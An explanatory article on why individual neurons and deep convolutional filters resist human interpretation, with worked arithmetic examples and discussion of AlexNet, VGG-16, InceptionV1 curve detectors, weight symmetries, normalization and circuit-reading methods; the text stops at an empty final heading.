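# Why individual neurons and multi-channel convolutional filters resist direct human interpretation

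## What are neurons and convolutional filters, and what is it to interpret one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The numbers that govern those steps, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what the trained arithmetic does. Much of it begins with the neuron, the smallest part of a network that looks as if it might have its own function, and with the convolutional filter, the form a neuron's weights take in many image-processing networks.

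### One neuron

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and puts the total through a fixed function:

activation = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the inputs. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Increasing an input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

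The function f is usually simple. The standard example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The function has to be nonlinear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without f, fifty layers could compute no more than one layer could.

When a neuron has two inputs, a drawing can show where it is active. Fleuret's lecture notes *Looking at parameters* do this for a network of 20 neurons that learns to separate points inside a disk from points outside it. Each neuron corresponds to a straight line, w·x + b = 0. The neuron outputs zero on one side of the line, and on the other its output grows with distance from the line. The lines start at random, and training gradually arranges them radially around the disk. These neurons are easy to understand, which makes them a useful reference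 when considering neurons with thousands of inputs.

### A convolution by hand

A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. An edge in the top left corner of a photograph looks much like an edge in the bottom right, so a network that learned separate weights for each position would learn the same thing many times.

In a greyscale image, each pixel is a brightness value. Below are a 3×3 filter for vertical edges and three image patches to try it on.

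```
 filter        bright to dark     uniform       dark to bright
1  0  -1          9  9  1         9  9  9          1  1  9
1  0  -1          9  9  1         9  9  9          1  1  9
1  0  -1          9  9  1         9  9  9          1  1  9
```

Applying the filter means multiplying each weight by the pixel in the same place and adding up the nine products. On the bright-to-dark patch, the left column gives 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, the middle column gives 0, and the right column gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, for a total of 24. On the uniform patch, the two outer columns cancel, 27 − 27 = 0. The dark-to-bright patch gives 3 − 27 = −24, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron also outputs 0 for a perfectly horizontal edge, where the pixels within each row are equal.

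The bias sets how strong an edge must be to produce a positive output. With b = −10, the sharp edge above still gives 24 − 10 = 14, but a faint edge, with 5s on the left and 3s on the right, gives 15 − 9 − 10 = −4, which ReLU turns into zero.

The filter then slides across the image, and a 3×3 filter fits in sixteen positions on a 6×6 image. If the image's left half is 9 and its right half is 1, the filter (with no bias) produces a 4×4 grid in which every row is 0, 24, 24, 0. The grid shows roughly where the edge is. One convolutional neuron therefore has many activations for each image, one per position, all from the same weights. Strictly speaking, this operation is cross-correlation, since convolution in mathematics flips the filter first. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that this makes no practical difference, because a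 network that flipped its filters would learn them the other way round.

Training can produce such a filter without anyone choosing its weights. In an example from the same chapter, a hand-written edge filter with two weights, 1 and −1, is applied to a small black-and-white image. A second filter, with random initial weights, is then trained to reproduce the first filter's output. After ten rounds of adjustment, its weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. Both filters use the same arithmetic, but someone has to examine the second filter's learned weights to recognise that it detects edges.

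### Several channels

A colour photograph has three brightness grids, for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel, and a filter needs a separate two-dimensional slice of weights for each one. The layer applies every slice to its own channel and adds the results together. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works an example with two channels and 2×2 slices:

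- first channel: 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37
- second channel: 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19
- output: 37 + 19 = 56

A filter is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth, where the depth is the number of input channels. Each filter produces one output grid, regardless of the number of input channels. A layer normally has many filters, and their stacked grids form the channels of the next layer's input. A layer's weights together form a four-dimensional array with dimensions output channels × input channels × height × width.

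From the second layer on, the inputs are activations of earlier neurons rather than pixels, and each position in a later grid depends on a wider area of the original image. With two layers of 2×2 filters, each final output depends on a 3×3 area, and more layers widen it further.

Here, a neuron in a convolutional layer means one filter together with the whole grid it produces, though some people count every position in the grid as a separate neuron. *NeurFlow* (2025), a method for explaining vision networks through groups of neurons, also uses the word this way. It applies "neuron" to either a unit in an ordinary layer or a whole feature map, which is another name for the output grid.

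### Three places to look for neurons

AlexNet is an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters (weights and biases).

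Two years later, *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a more accurate classifier with 22 layers and about a twelfth as many parameters. Its modules run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results. Researchers have studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron more closely than any other image classifier.

Language models also have neurons, in blocks called MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these blocks alternate with attention blocks, which carry information between positions in the text. Both kinds of block add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream.

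AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11×11×3, or 363 weights each. Its third layer has 384 filters of 3×3×256, or 2,304 weights each and 884,736 in total. Krizhevsky and colleagues counted a separate neuron for each filter at each position, which gives 290,400 neurons in the first layer and 650,000 in the whole network. Here, each filter counts as one neuron, so the first layer has 96.

### What would count as interpreting one?

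Interpreting a neuron can mean answering any of three questions. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to answer all three for the curve detectors, a family of neurons in InceptionV1, which makes these neurons a good example for telling the questions apart.

One way to interpret a neuron is to find what makes it respond. Olah and colleagues adjusted the pixels of generated images to raise the neuron's activation, and the resulting images showed curves. The photographs that activated it most also contained curves at the expected angle. When they tested it on drawn shapes, the neuron responded to curves near one orientation but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. These tests examine only the neuron's inputs and activation, not the computation between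 them. They could also miss a rare second kind of image that activates the neuron, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged. Some work limits interpretation to what makes a neuron respond. *NeurFlow*, for example, defines a neuron's concept as the set of image patches that activate it most strongly.

A person could be sure that a neuron responds to curves without knowing how its weights compute that response. To find out how, Olah and colleagues looked at the slice of weights that connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron's activation rises when the earlier one is active at successive points along that shape. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there. As a check, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the result behaved much like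 the original.

Recent language models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which have a slightly different formula (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). A gated neuron has two lists of input weights. It computes a weighted sum with each list, passes one sum through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the two results. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and explaining how the neuron works requires explaining both lists.

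Interpreting a neuron also involves finding out how the rest of the network uses its activation. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 feed later neurons that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. In a language model, each MLP neuron also has a list of output weights, called its output vector. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) explains that the model scales this vector by the activation and adds it to the residual stream, where it can make particular words more or less likely.

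The most direct way to find out how a network uses a neuron is to remove it, which researchers call ablation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and found six neurons in six different layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's most likely next word is "essential", with probability 0.75, but without the six neurons it is "crucial". Across 8,000 passages ending in "an", the intact model's most likely next word had an average probability of 0.57, and removing the six neurons changed that word's probability by 0.42 on average. When the researchers instead kept only these six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, plus four that matter for almost any text, the same probability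 changed by only 0.08.

This is unusually strong evidence about use, but only for the group. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage because the others make up for it, so the network may hardly depend on an individual neuron.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Gerstner and Schütze give the clearest reason. For each neuron in 12 language models, they compared what activates it with what it adds to the residual stream by measuring the angle between its input and output weights. Some neurons respond to a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, while others respond to a direction and subtract it. If two neurons both respond when the model is leaning towards "review" as the next word, but one strengthens that prediction and the other weakens it, a list of the texts that activate them would make them look alike. In all 12 models, the typical neuron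 leans towards adding in the early layers and towards subtracting in the last ones, so subtracting neurons are not rare. Some newer labelling methods cover both input and output. *Circuit Insights* (2025), for instance, prompts a language model to state what triggers a neuron and what the neuron then does.

### Everything visible, nothing labelled

These questions are hard even with complete access to the network. Anyone can download AlexNet and print all 60 million of its parameters, or feed it a photograph and print every activation in every layer. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. The operations are also simple, consisting of multiplication, addition and replacing negative numbers with zero.

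The vertical-edge filter was easy to read because the reader already knew that its inputs were the brightnesses of neighboring pixels in a picture. For the same reason, a first-layer filter can be viewed as a small image. Now suppose that one of the 2,304 weights of a filter in AlexNet's third layer is 0.03, in the top left corner of the slice for channel 141. This weight means that a higher value in channel 141 at that position raises the filter's activation slightly. But channel 141 is the output of another neuron that nobody has interpreted, and that neuron depends in turn on other uninterpreted outputs. The channel's number doesn't help either, because the order of the channels is arbitrary and channel 142 may be unrelated. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) write in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that in hidden layers "the meaning of the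 channels is lost".

Researchers disagree about whether each channel has a meaning that someone could recover. Olah and colleagues, who say they spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, believed that the typical neuron is understandable, but acknowledged that many researchers were deeply sceptical. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

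## Why can first-layer filters be viewed as images, but not deeper ones?

The three slices of each filter in AlexNet's first layer apply to the red, green and blue grids of the photograph, so a program can display each of the 96 filters as an 11×11 colour image. It shifts and stretches the weights to fit the screen's brightness range, with zero as mid-grey, and uses the three slices as the image's red, green and blue parts. Many of the images show edges or stripes at various angles, and others show blobs of colour. Fleuret prints filters from a variant of AlexNet with 64 first-layer filters, and describes one as a round green spot on red and another as a diagonal red strip on blue.

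The picture is also a good guide to what the filter responds to. Among image patches with the same overall contrast, measured as the sum of squared differences from mid-grey, the weighted sum w·x is largest for the patch whose values are proportional to the weights. That patch looks like the filter. For example, a filter that looks like a red strip on blue responds most strongly to that pattern.

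### A late filter in VGG-16

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. All its convolutional filters are 3×3, and the number of channels grows from 64 in the first layer to 512 in the last ones. A filter in the last convolutional layer is therefore 3×3×512, which makes 4,608 weights in 512 slices of nine pixels each.

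A screen has three colour channels and this filter has 512, so it can't be shown as one colour picture. Showing each channel as a separate grey tile takes 512 tiles per filter, or 262,144 for the layer's 512 filters. Adjacent weights in a tile apply to places 16 pixels apart in the photograph, because four rounds of pooling come before this layer and each halves the height and width of the grid. Each of the nine inputs under a tile depends on an area 164 pixels wide, in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

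The rule about the best-matching patch still holds here, but it is much less useful. The input that would match the filter is a pattern of activations across 512 channels, which a person can't view as an image. After ReLU, activations can't be negative, so no input can match the filter's negative weights. There may also be no photograph that produces the best non-negative pattern.

Small filters are hard to read even when their input channels are red, green and blue. VGG-16's first-layer filters are 3×3×3, and nine coloured pixels can show little more than a colour and a direction of change. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that AlexNet's 11×11 filters are large enough for patterns to be visible. Simonyan and Zisserman chose 3×3 because it is the smallest size with a left and right, a top and bottom, and a centre. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover a 7×7 area with 27C² weights, where C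 is the number of channels, while a single 7×7 layer has 49C². A pattern that would fit in one large AlexNet filter may therefore be spread over several layers of VGG-16.

Slices of deeper filters can also have visible structure. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) plots filters from every layer of AlexNet, choosing ones with about the median fit to a model of light and dark stripes. All of these have a visible orientation, and the fit improves in later layers. But a visible stripe in a slice does not show what that slice's channel represents.

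### Is the number of channels the obstacle?

The number of channels might seem to explain the difference, since AlexNet's first-layer filters have three channels and VGG-16's late filters have 512. We can check this using networks that have many channels in their first layer.

A hyperspectral camera records many narrow bands of wavelength, often more than a hundred, while an ordinary camera records three. *Going Deeper with Contextual CNN for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2016) describes a network whose first-layer filters are 1×1×B, 3×3×B and 5×5×B, where B is the number of bands. A 1×1×B filter covers a single pixel, so it has no spatial pattern to view as an image. But a specialist could plot its weights against wavelength and compare the curve with the light that crops or minerals reflect.

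Filters can have readable weights without being images. *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification* (2025) examines first-layer filters that slide along recordings of a sleeping person's body signals. Applying a Fourier transform, which splits a waveform into frequencies, to the weights shows which frequencies the filters respond to. This is useful because specialists already use frequencies to tell the stages of sleep apart.

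The clearest case comes from drug design. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (2018), Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues examined a network that scores how well a small molecule (a ligand) fits into a protein. The network's input is a cube of space 24 ångströms wide, divided into a three-dimensional grid with 35 channels, each recording where atoms of one type lie. Sixteen of the types belong to the protein, such as zinc or a nitrogen that can accept a hydrogen bond, and 19 belong to the ligand, such as chlorine. Each of the 32 first-layer filters has 35×3×3×3, or 945, weights, compared with 363 for a first-layer filter in AlexNet.

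Hochuli and colleagues averaged each filter's 27 weights for each atom type. Some filters concentrate on the protein and others on the ligand, though most have positive and negative weights for several atom types. Metals, which are rare in the data, have low average weights in all 32 filters, and the researchers suggested merging them into one channel. Nine filters have mostly negative weights for the common protein atoms and a negative bias, so their totals are probably negative almost everywhere and ReLU turns them into zero. The researchers thought that these filters might be doing nothing and that a network with fewer filters might work equally well, but they also considered it possible that the nine detect some subtle spatial pattern. Which is true can't be determined from the weights alone, but removing the nine filters would test it.

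The individual weights show spatial patterns too. For several hydrogen-bonding atom types, the weights form alternating positive and negative bands. Some filters have a large weight in the centre and weights of the opposite sign around it, as edge detectors for images do.

Yet Hochuli and colleagues say that only the first layer's weights can be interpreted in this way, because only that layer's channels correspond to atom types. The second layer has 32 input channels, one for each first-layer filter, while the first layer has 35, so the number of channels can't be what makes the second layer harder to read. It lacks a list of what its channels stand for. Size still matters, since checking 512 labelled slices would take far longer than checking 35, but a reader with labels would at least know what to check.

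### Reordering and rescaling

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show why the order of hidden channels is arbitrary.

```
A      = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)
B      = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 4)
output = 3A + 5B
```

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, A is 4 and B is 1, so the output is 12 + 5 = 17. Swapping the two neurons along with their outgoing weights gives 5 + 12 = 17. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. In a convolutional layer, filter 141 can move to position 12 as long as slice 141 of every filter in the next layer moves there too. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, calculate that a layer of 128 neurons has about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders. They also note that networks trained separately often reach the same solution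 with the channels in a different order. Researchers who want to average two such networks therefore have to match up their channels first.

The size of a raw weight is also partly arbitrary. For example, someone could multiply neuron A's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10.

```
A      = ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂ + 10)
output = 0.3A + 5B
```

For the same input, A is now 40, and the output is 0.3 × 40 + 5 = 17, as before. With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, A's total was −1 and is now −10, and ReLU turns both into zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which in the notation used here is

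(w, b, v) → (aw, ab, v/a), for any a > 0

where v stands for the neuron's outgoing weights. The rule works because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) when a is positive. It fails for negative a, since ReLU(4) is 4 but ReLU(−4) is 0.

A contributes 12 of the 17 in both versions. Judged by outgoing weights alone, though, B looks slightly more important in the first version, where the weights are 3 and 5, and about 17 times as important in the second, where they are 0.3 and 5. The product of weight and activation is a safer measure because the rescaling doesn't change it, though it depends on the input.

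Reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling does not work with functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. The gated neurons in recent language models allow a different kind of rescaling. Reversing the sign of every output weight, and of every weight in the sum that skips the nonlinear function, leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, so even the sign of its activation is arbitrary.

The first layer's input channels can't be reordered or rescaled in this way, because the data fix them. Swapping red and blue would mean changing the photographs too. The first-layer filters can be reordered, or all of a filter's weights scaled up by the same factor, but the filter's picture still shows the same edge in the same colours. In a deeper layer, rescaling an input channel multiplies every weight in that channel's slice of the filter by the same positive number. This preserves the pattern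 within each slice but makes comparisons between slices of the same filter unreliable.

These are almost the only freedoms. Deng and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, no other smooth rule for changing the weights (smooth in a technical sense called quasianalytic) preserves the network's function at every setting of its weights. Particular networks can have more freedom. For example, if a neuron is never active, its outgoing weights can take any values. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggests that such extra freedom becomes more likely as networks get deeper and less likely as the input and the layers get wider together. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), when a network lacks this extra freedom, someone can often work out its weights by feeding it inputs and observing its outputs, but can't determine the order of the neurons or the scale of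 their weights.

Residual networks restrict these freedoms further. They add a block's input to its output through a shortcut, so any reordering or rescaling of the channels that the shortcut carries has to be the same on both sides. Many networks are also trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to balance the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. This makes the sizes of trained weights less arbitrary than the rule allows, but it doesn't fix the order of the channels.

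### What normalization changes

VGG-16 has no normalization layers, so the ReLU rule applies to it directly. Many later image classifiers use batch normalization, which takes each channel's totals over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a filter's totals on three images are 2, 4 and 6, the normalized values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the filter by 10 gives totals of 20, 40 and 60, and the normalized values are still −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The outgoing weights don't need to change at all. *Norm matters* (2018) expresses this as

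BN(‖w‖ŵ·x) = BN(ŵ·x)

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights and ŵ is their pattern with the size divided out. After training, the layer normally uses a stored mean and standard deviation, and these have to change along with the filter.

Batch normalization then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, so a large value can come from the scale even when the filter's weights are small. The scales and shifts aren't unique either, because in a ReLU network with batch normalization in every layer, multiplying all the scales and shifts of any layer but the last by the same positive number doesn't change the network's output (*Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, 2018).

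Layer normalization differs because it uses the mean and standard deviation across all the neurons in a layer. If one neuron's incoming weights grow tenfold, its total grows relative to the others and the layer's output changes. *Layer Normalization* (2016) shows that the output stays the same only when the whole weight matrix grows by the same factor. Anyone comparing raw weights therefore has to know which normalization the network uses and where.

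### Three barriers to reading hidden weights

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, identify three barriers to understanding weights between hidden layers: lack of context, indirect interactions, and dimensionality and scale. They compare a trained network to a compiled program, whose instructions move values between unnamed storage slots. People who reverse-engineer such a program name the slots as they work out what each one holds.

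Weights lack context because the neurons at both ends have no labels to show what they represent. Several methods try to supply these labels, for example with images that strongly activate a channel.

Indirect interactions arise because a weight connects only neighbouring layers, while the connection that matters may run through several. InceptionV1 has bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into a few before larger filters that need more computation. Voss and colleagues found that the squeezed channels are often polysemantic, so the connection between the wider layers on either side can be easier to understand, though no single weight represents it. If one neuron feeds a second with weight 2, and the second feeds a third with weight −3, then raising the first neuron's activation by 1 lowers the third's total by 6 as long as the second neuron is active. If ReLU holds the second neuron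 at zero, a small change in the first has no effect on the third.

Dimensionality and scale make it difficult to choose which connections to examine. Voss and colleagues usually started with the largest weights. That left a long tail of small weights, too many to examine, and the researchers did not know how much of the network's behaviour depended on these.

Large weights can mislead as well, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) shows in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers multiplied out the model's weight matrices to obtain the direct effect of each token (a word or piece of a word) on each possible next token, and did the same for other parts of the model, which gave about 331 million connections. The largest connection for the token "IN" favours "utions" after it. But "utions" never follows "IN"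 in the training text, so the connection can only make the predictions worse. The researchers attribute it to compression, since thousands of tokens and other components have to share only 256 channels.

They then ranked the connections from "IN" by how much each one changes the model's predictions on real text. "utions" fell far down the list, and "E", which completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, came second. Size was a better guide in a part of the model that responds to Chinese text, where the largest connections favour the bytes that begin Chinese characters and do help. Across the model, however, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The researchers could remove the least effective 70% with almost no loss of accuracy, but to identify them, they had to measure the connections' effects on about 537 million tokens of text.

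## Can a deep filter's weights be read once its channels are labelled?

Some deep filters' weights can be read once their channels are labelled. The best-studied cases come from the Circuits project, a series of articles that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere published in 2020 and 2021. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides of a 2020 talk, Olah proposed finding out what every neuron responds to and then reading the weights between them. By then the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. The share was about 80% in the early layers, where most of the detailed examples come from.

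### Labels and slices

The project's usual label for a channel was a feature visualization, an image optimized to activate the neuron strongly. With these labels in hand, reading a filter by the method of *Visualizing Weights* takes four steps:

1. Choose a neuron, which fixes the filter.
2. Find the input channels whose slices contain the largest weights.
3. Draw each of those slices as a small grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones.
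4. Put the feature visualization of the input channel next to each grid, and that of the chosen neuron next to the whole set.

When one family of related neurons feeds another, a larger table can show all the slices between them, with one family along the top and the other down the side.

A filter can also be read one position at a time. The weights at each position, one per input channel, form a direction that feature visualization can turn into an image. For a neuron that detects cars, the grid of images shows windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This gives a quick overview of the whole filter, but each position gets only one image, so the method fails if a position has large weights for several very different things.

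### The curve detectors

InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their main inputs are cruder curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. The slices that connect the cruder curve detectors to the ones in mixed3b are 5×5. The two slices below are for a neuron that detects arches, with weights made up to show the pattern. The drawing leaves out the bottom two rows of each slice, which contain only zeros.

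```
from early arch detector       from early upside-down
                               arch detector
 0   2   2   2   0              0  -1  -1  -1   0
 2   0  -1   0   2             -1   0   0   0  -1
 1  -1  -1  -1   1             -1   0   0   0  -1
```

Suppose a photograph contains an arch, and the early arch detector has an activation of 1 at the seven positions along it. The total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12. If the same detector is active along the straight third row instead, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. A busy texture might activate both early detectors at all seven positions along the arch, giving a total of 12 − 7 = 5. The neuron therefore responds more to a clean curve than to a texture that contains curved pieces.

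In the trained slices, when an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later one's, Olah and colleagues often found larger positive weights on the side of the curve that the early detector matches better. The whole pattern of weights also rotates from one later detector to the next, along with the preferred orientation. Nobody built rotation into the network, so finding it in the weights is good evidence that the pattern isn't a coincidence. Because of the rotation, someone who understands one of the ten detectors understands most of what there is to know about the other nine.

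Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four of them, the tests with optimized images, photographs, drawn shapes and rotation, don't involve reading weights, so they establish the label before anyone looks at a slice. This matters because a person who hopes to see a curve in a grid of 25 numbers may well find one. The other three are the pattern of the incoming weights, the way later neurons use the detectors, and the hand-written replacement.

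The ten neurons are not a complete set, however. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, which look for features spread over several neurons, found curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covers. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and those extra features as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. This does not change what the slices mean, but an individual curve detector may not be a natural unit.

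### Writing the weights by hand

The hand-written replacement is the strongest evidence that the weights can be read. Olah wrote a Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, starting with edge filters and ending with curve detectors. The network has about 50,000 weights, but a short program can produce them because so many neurons are rotated copies of one another.

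Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared their hand-written curve detectors with the trained ones by measuring how both respond to drawn curves. The hand-written neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they don't cope as well with different colours and textures. The researchers had therefore found a working method that resembles the network's own method for handling shape, but they hadn't accounted for everything the trained weights do. Some of the small weights they left out may make the trained detectors more tolerant of changes in colour and texture.

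Editing a network is another way to check a reading of its weights. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers of InceptionV1, with one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, and later neurons respond to both. A neuron for a head with a neck has positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. If this reading is correct, removing the right-facing neuron should cause errors on animals that face right. Olah reports that the network misclassified these animals when the neuron was removed.

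Similar circuits occur outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, three image models that use attention layers instead of convolutions. In all three, features for lines at different angles combine into features for curves.

### Compressing the channels to three colours

Going through hundreds of slices takes a long time, even with labels, so the Circuits researchers also compressed the input channels to three and displayed those as red, green and blue. They used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. The large table has a row for each position in a filter and a column for each input channel. One small table defines three factors, each a fixed mixture of input channels, and the other gives the amount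 of each factor at each position. Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers, but weights can be negative, so the researchers used a one-sided version that requires only one of the small tables to be non-negative.

A made-up filter with two positions and four channels is simple enough to need only two factors:

```
                 ch 1   ch 2   ch 3   ch 4
left weights       2      4     -1     -3
right weights     -1     -2      2      6

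factor P           1      2      0      0
factor Q           0      0      1      3

left  =  2P - 1Q
right = -1P + 2Q
```

The eight weights reduce to four amounts. If channels 1 and 2 respond to fine texture and channels 3 and 4 to smooth areas, the filter detects fine texture on the left beside a smooth area on the right.

InceptionV1 has a family of neurons called high-low frequency detectors, which seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected such neurons and were confused by them at first. When they factored the weights of six of them, two factors accounted for much of the structure, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas. Each neuron combines the two in a different spatial arrangement. More than one circuit could make these neurons prefer one orientation, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the weights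 to determine how the preference arises. For one of the neurons, most input channels fall into two groups. One group has positive weights on the left and negative on the right, and the other has the reverse.

Someone still has to find out what each factor represents, by making a feature visualization of it or looking at the channels that contribute most to it. Without that step, the colour pictures show only that the weights have a spatial pattern. They can still reveal patterns shared across a whole layer. For example, in networks that average over the entire image after the last convolution, the filters in the last few layers all have horizontal bands.

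Factors have drawbacks too. Like a neuron, a factor can mix several causes. In addition, ReLU acts on each channel separately, not on factors. Suppose the totals of channels 1 and 2 are 4 and −2 before ReLU. Factor P mixes them in the ratio 1:2, which gives 4 − 4 = 0. After ReLU the two values are 4 and 0, and the same mixture gives 4. Factor P therefore can't be traced back into the previous layer as though it were a neuron. And if every filter has its own factors, getting an overall picture of the network requires converting them all back into neurons.

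### Expanded weights

The curve detectors receive their inputs through one of InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, a set of 1×1 filters in front of the 5×5 ones. To connect an early curve detector with a later one, the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together:

expanded slice (i → j) = Σₖ weight (i → k) × slice (k → j)

Here i is the early channel, j is the later neuron, and k runs over the squeezed channels in between. The result is a single 5×5 grid. All the curve slices in the Circuits articles are of this kind. Olah and colleagues note that the calculation ignores one ReLU. In practice, the researchers replaced each nonlinear function with the closest linear one, then had software calculate the gradient, which is how much the later neuron's total changes for a small change in the earlier one.

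Expanded weights can make a filter easier to understand. In mixed3b, neuron 208 responds to an area without colour in the centre of its field of view. Its strongest inputs are five neurons that tell black and white from colour, but their separate slices don't make their combined effect obvious. When the researchers expanded the weights back one more layer, the slices showed that together these inputs respond to an absence of colour in the centre. Expanding over several layers usually gives smooth, rounded patterns that resemble drawings of electron orbitals, which the researchers didn't know how to interpret.

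The method can also hide a strong connection completely. Boundary detectors, such as neuron 345 in mixed3b, respond to a change between fine texture and smooth areas in either direction. They get this ability by combining high-low frequency detectors of opposite kinds. In a simplified version, L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and on the right:

```
P        = ReLU(L - R)
Q        = ReLU(R - L)
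boundary = P + Q
```

When L = 4 and R = 0, P is 4 and Q is 0, so the boundary neuron's activation is 4. The activation is also 4 when L = 0 and R = 4, and it is 0 when there is fine texture on both sides or on neither. The neuron computes the size of the difference between L and R.

The expanded weights leave out the ReLUs, which gives (L − R) + (R − L) = 0, so every expanded weight is zero even though the boundary neuron responds to texture. An increase in L raises its activation when the left side already has more texture and lowers it when the right side does, and these effects cancel in the sum. *Visualizing Weights* shows the same cancellation for a real neuron two layers before neuron 345. That neuron strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but the expanded weights show almost none of that effect.

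A small expanded weight can therefore mean either that there is no connection or that two strong connections cancel out, and telling which requires looking at the layer in between. NMF doesn't solve this, because its basic version puts the two opposite kinds of high-low frequency detector into the same factor. The researchers suggest calculating the largest achievable gradient between the two neurons, calculating the gradient for a particular image, or collecting gradients from many images and sorting them into cases. The last two would handle the boundary detector well, but they require running the network on images as well as reading its weights.

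### Wrong and incomplete labels

If a channel's label is wrong, so is the explanation of every slice that uses it. Olah discusses a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of dogs' heads. The photographs alone don't show whether it detects whole heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on the head. Its feature visualization shows eyes, a snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which supports the idea that it detects whole heads. But a feature visualization shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, and can miss other things that activate it.

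Polysemantic neurons are a harder problem because no single label is right. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one slice of weights stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), such neurons limited earlier work on circuits in the later layers.

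It is also unclear how typical the published circuits are, because the researchers picked neurons they could explain rather than sampling filters at random and counting how many became readable. The closest available count is 3,000 understood neurons out of 10,000, but "understood" here refers to what the neurons respond to. Far fewer neurons have had their incoming weights explained and tested.

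### Ranking patterns without labels

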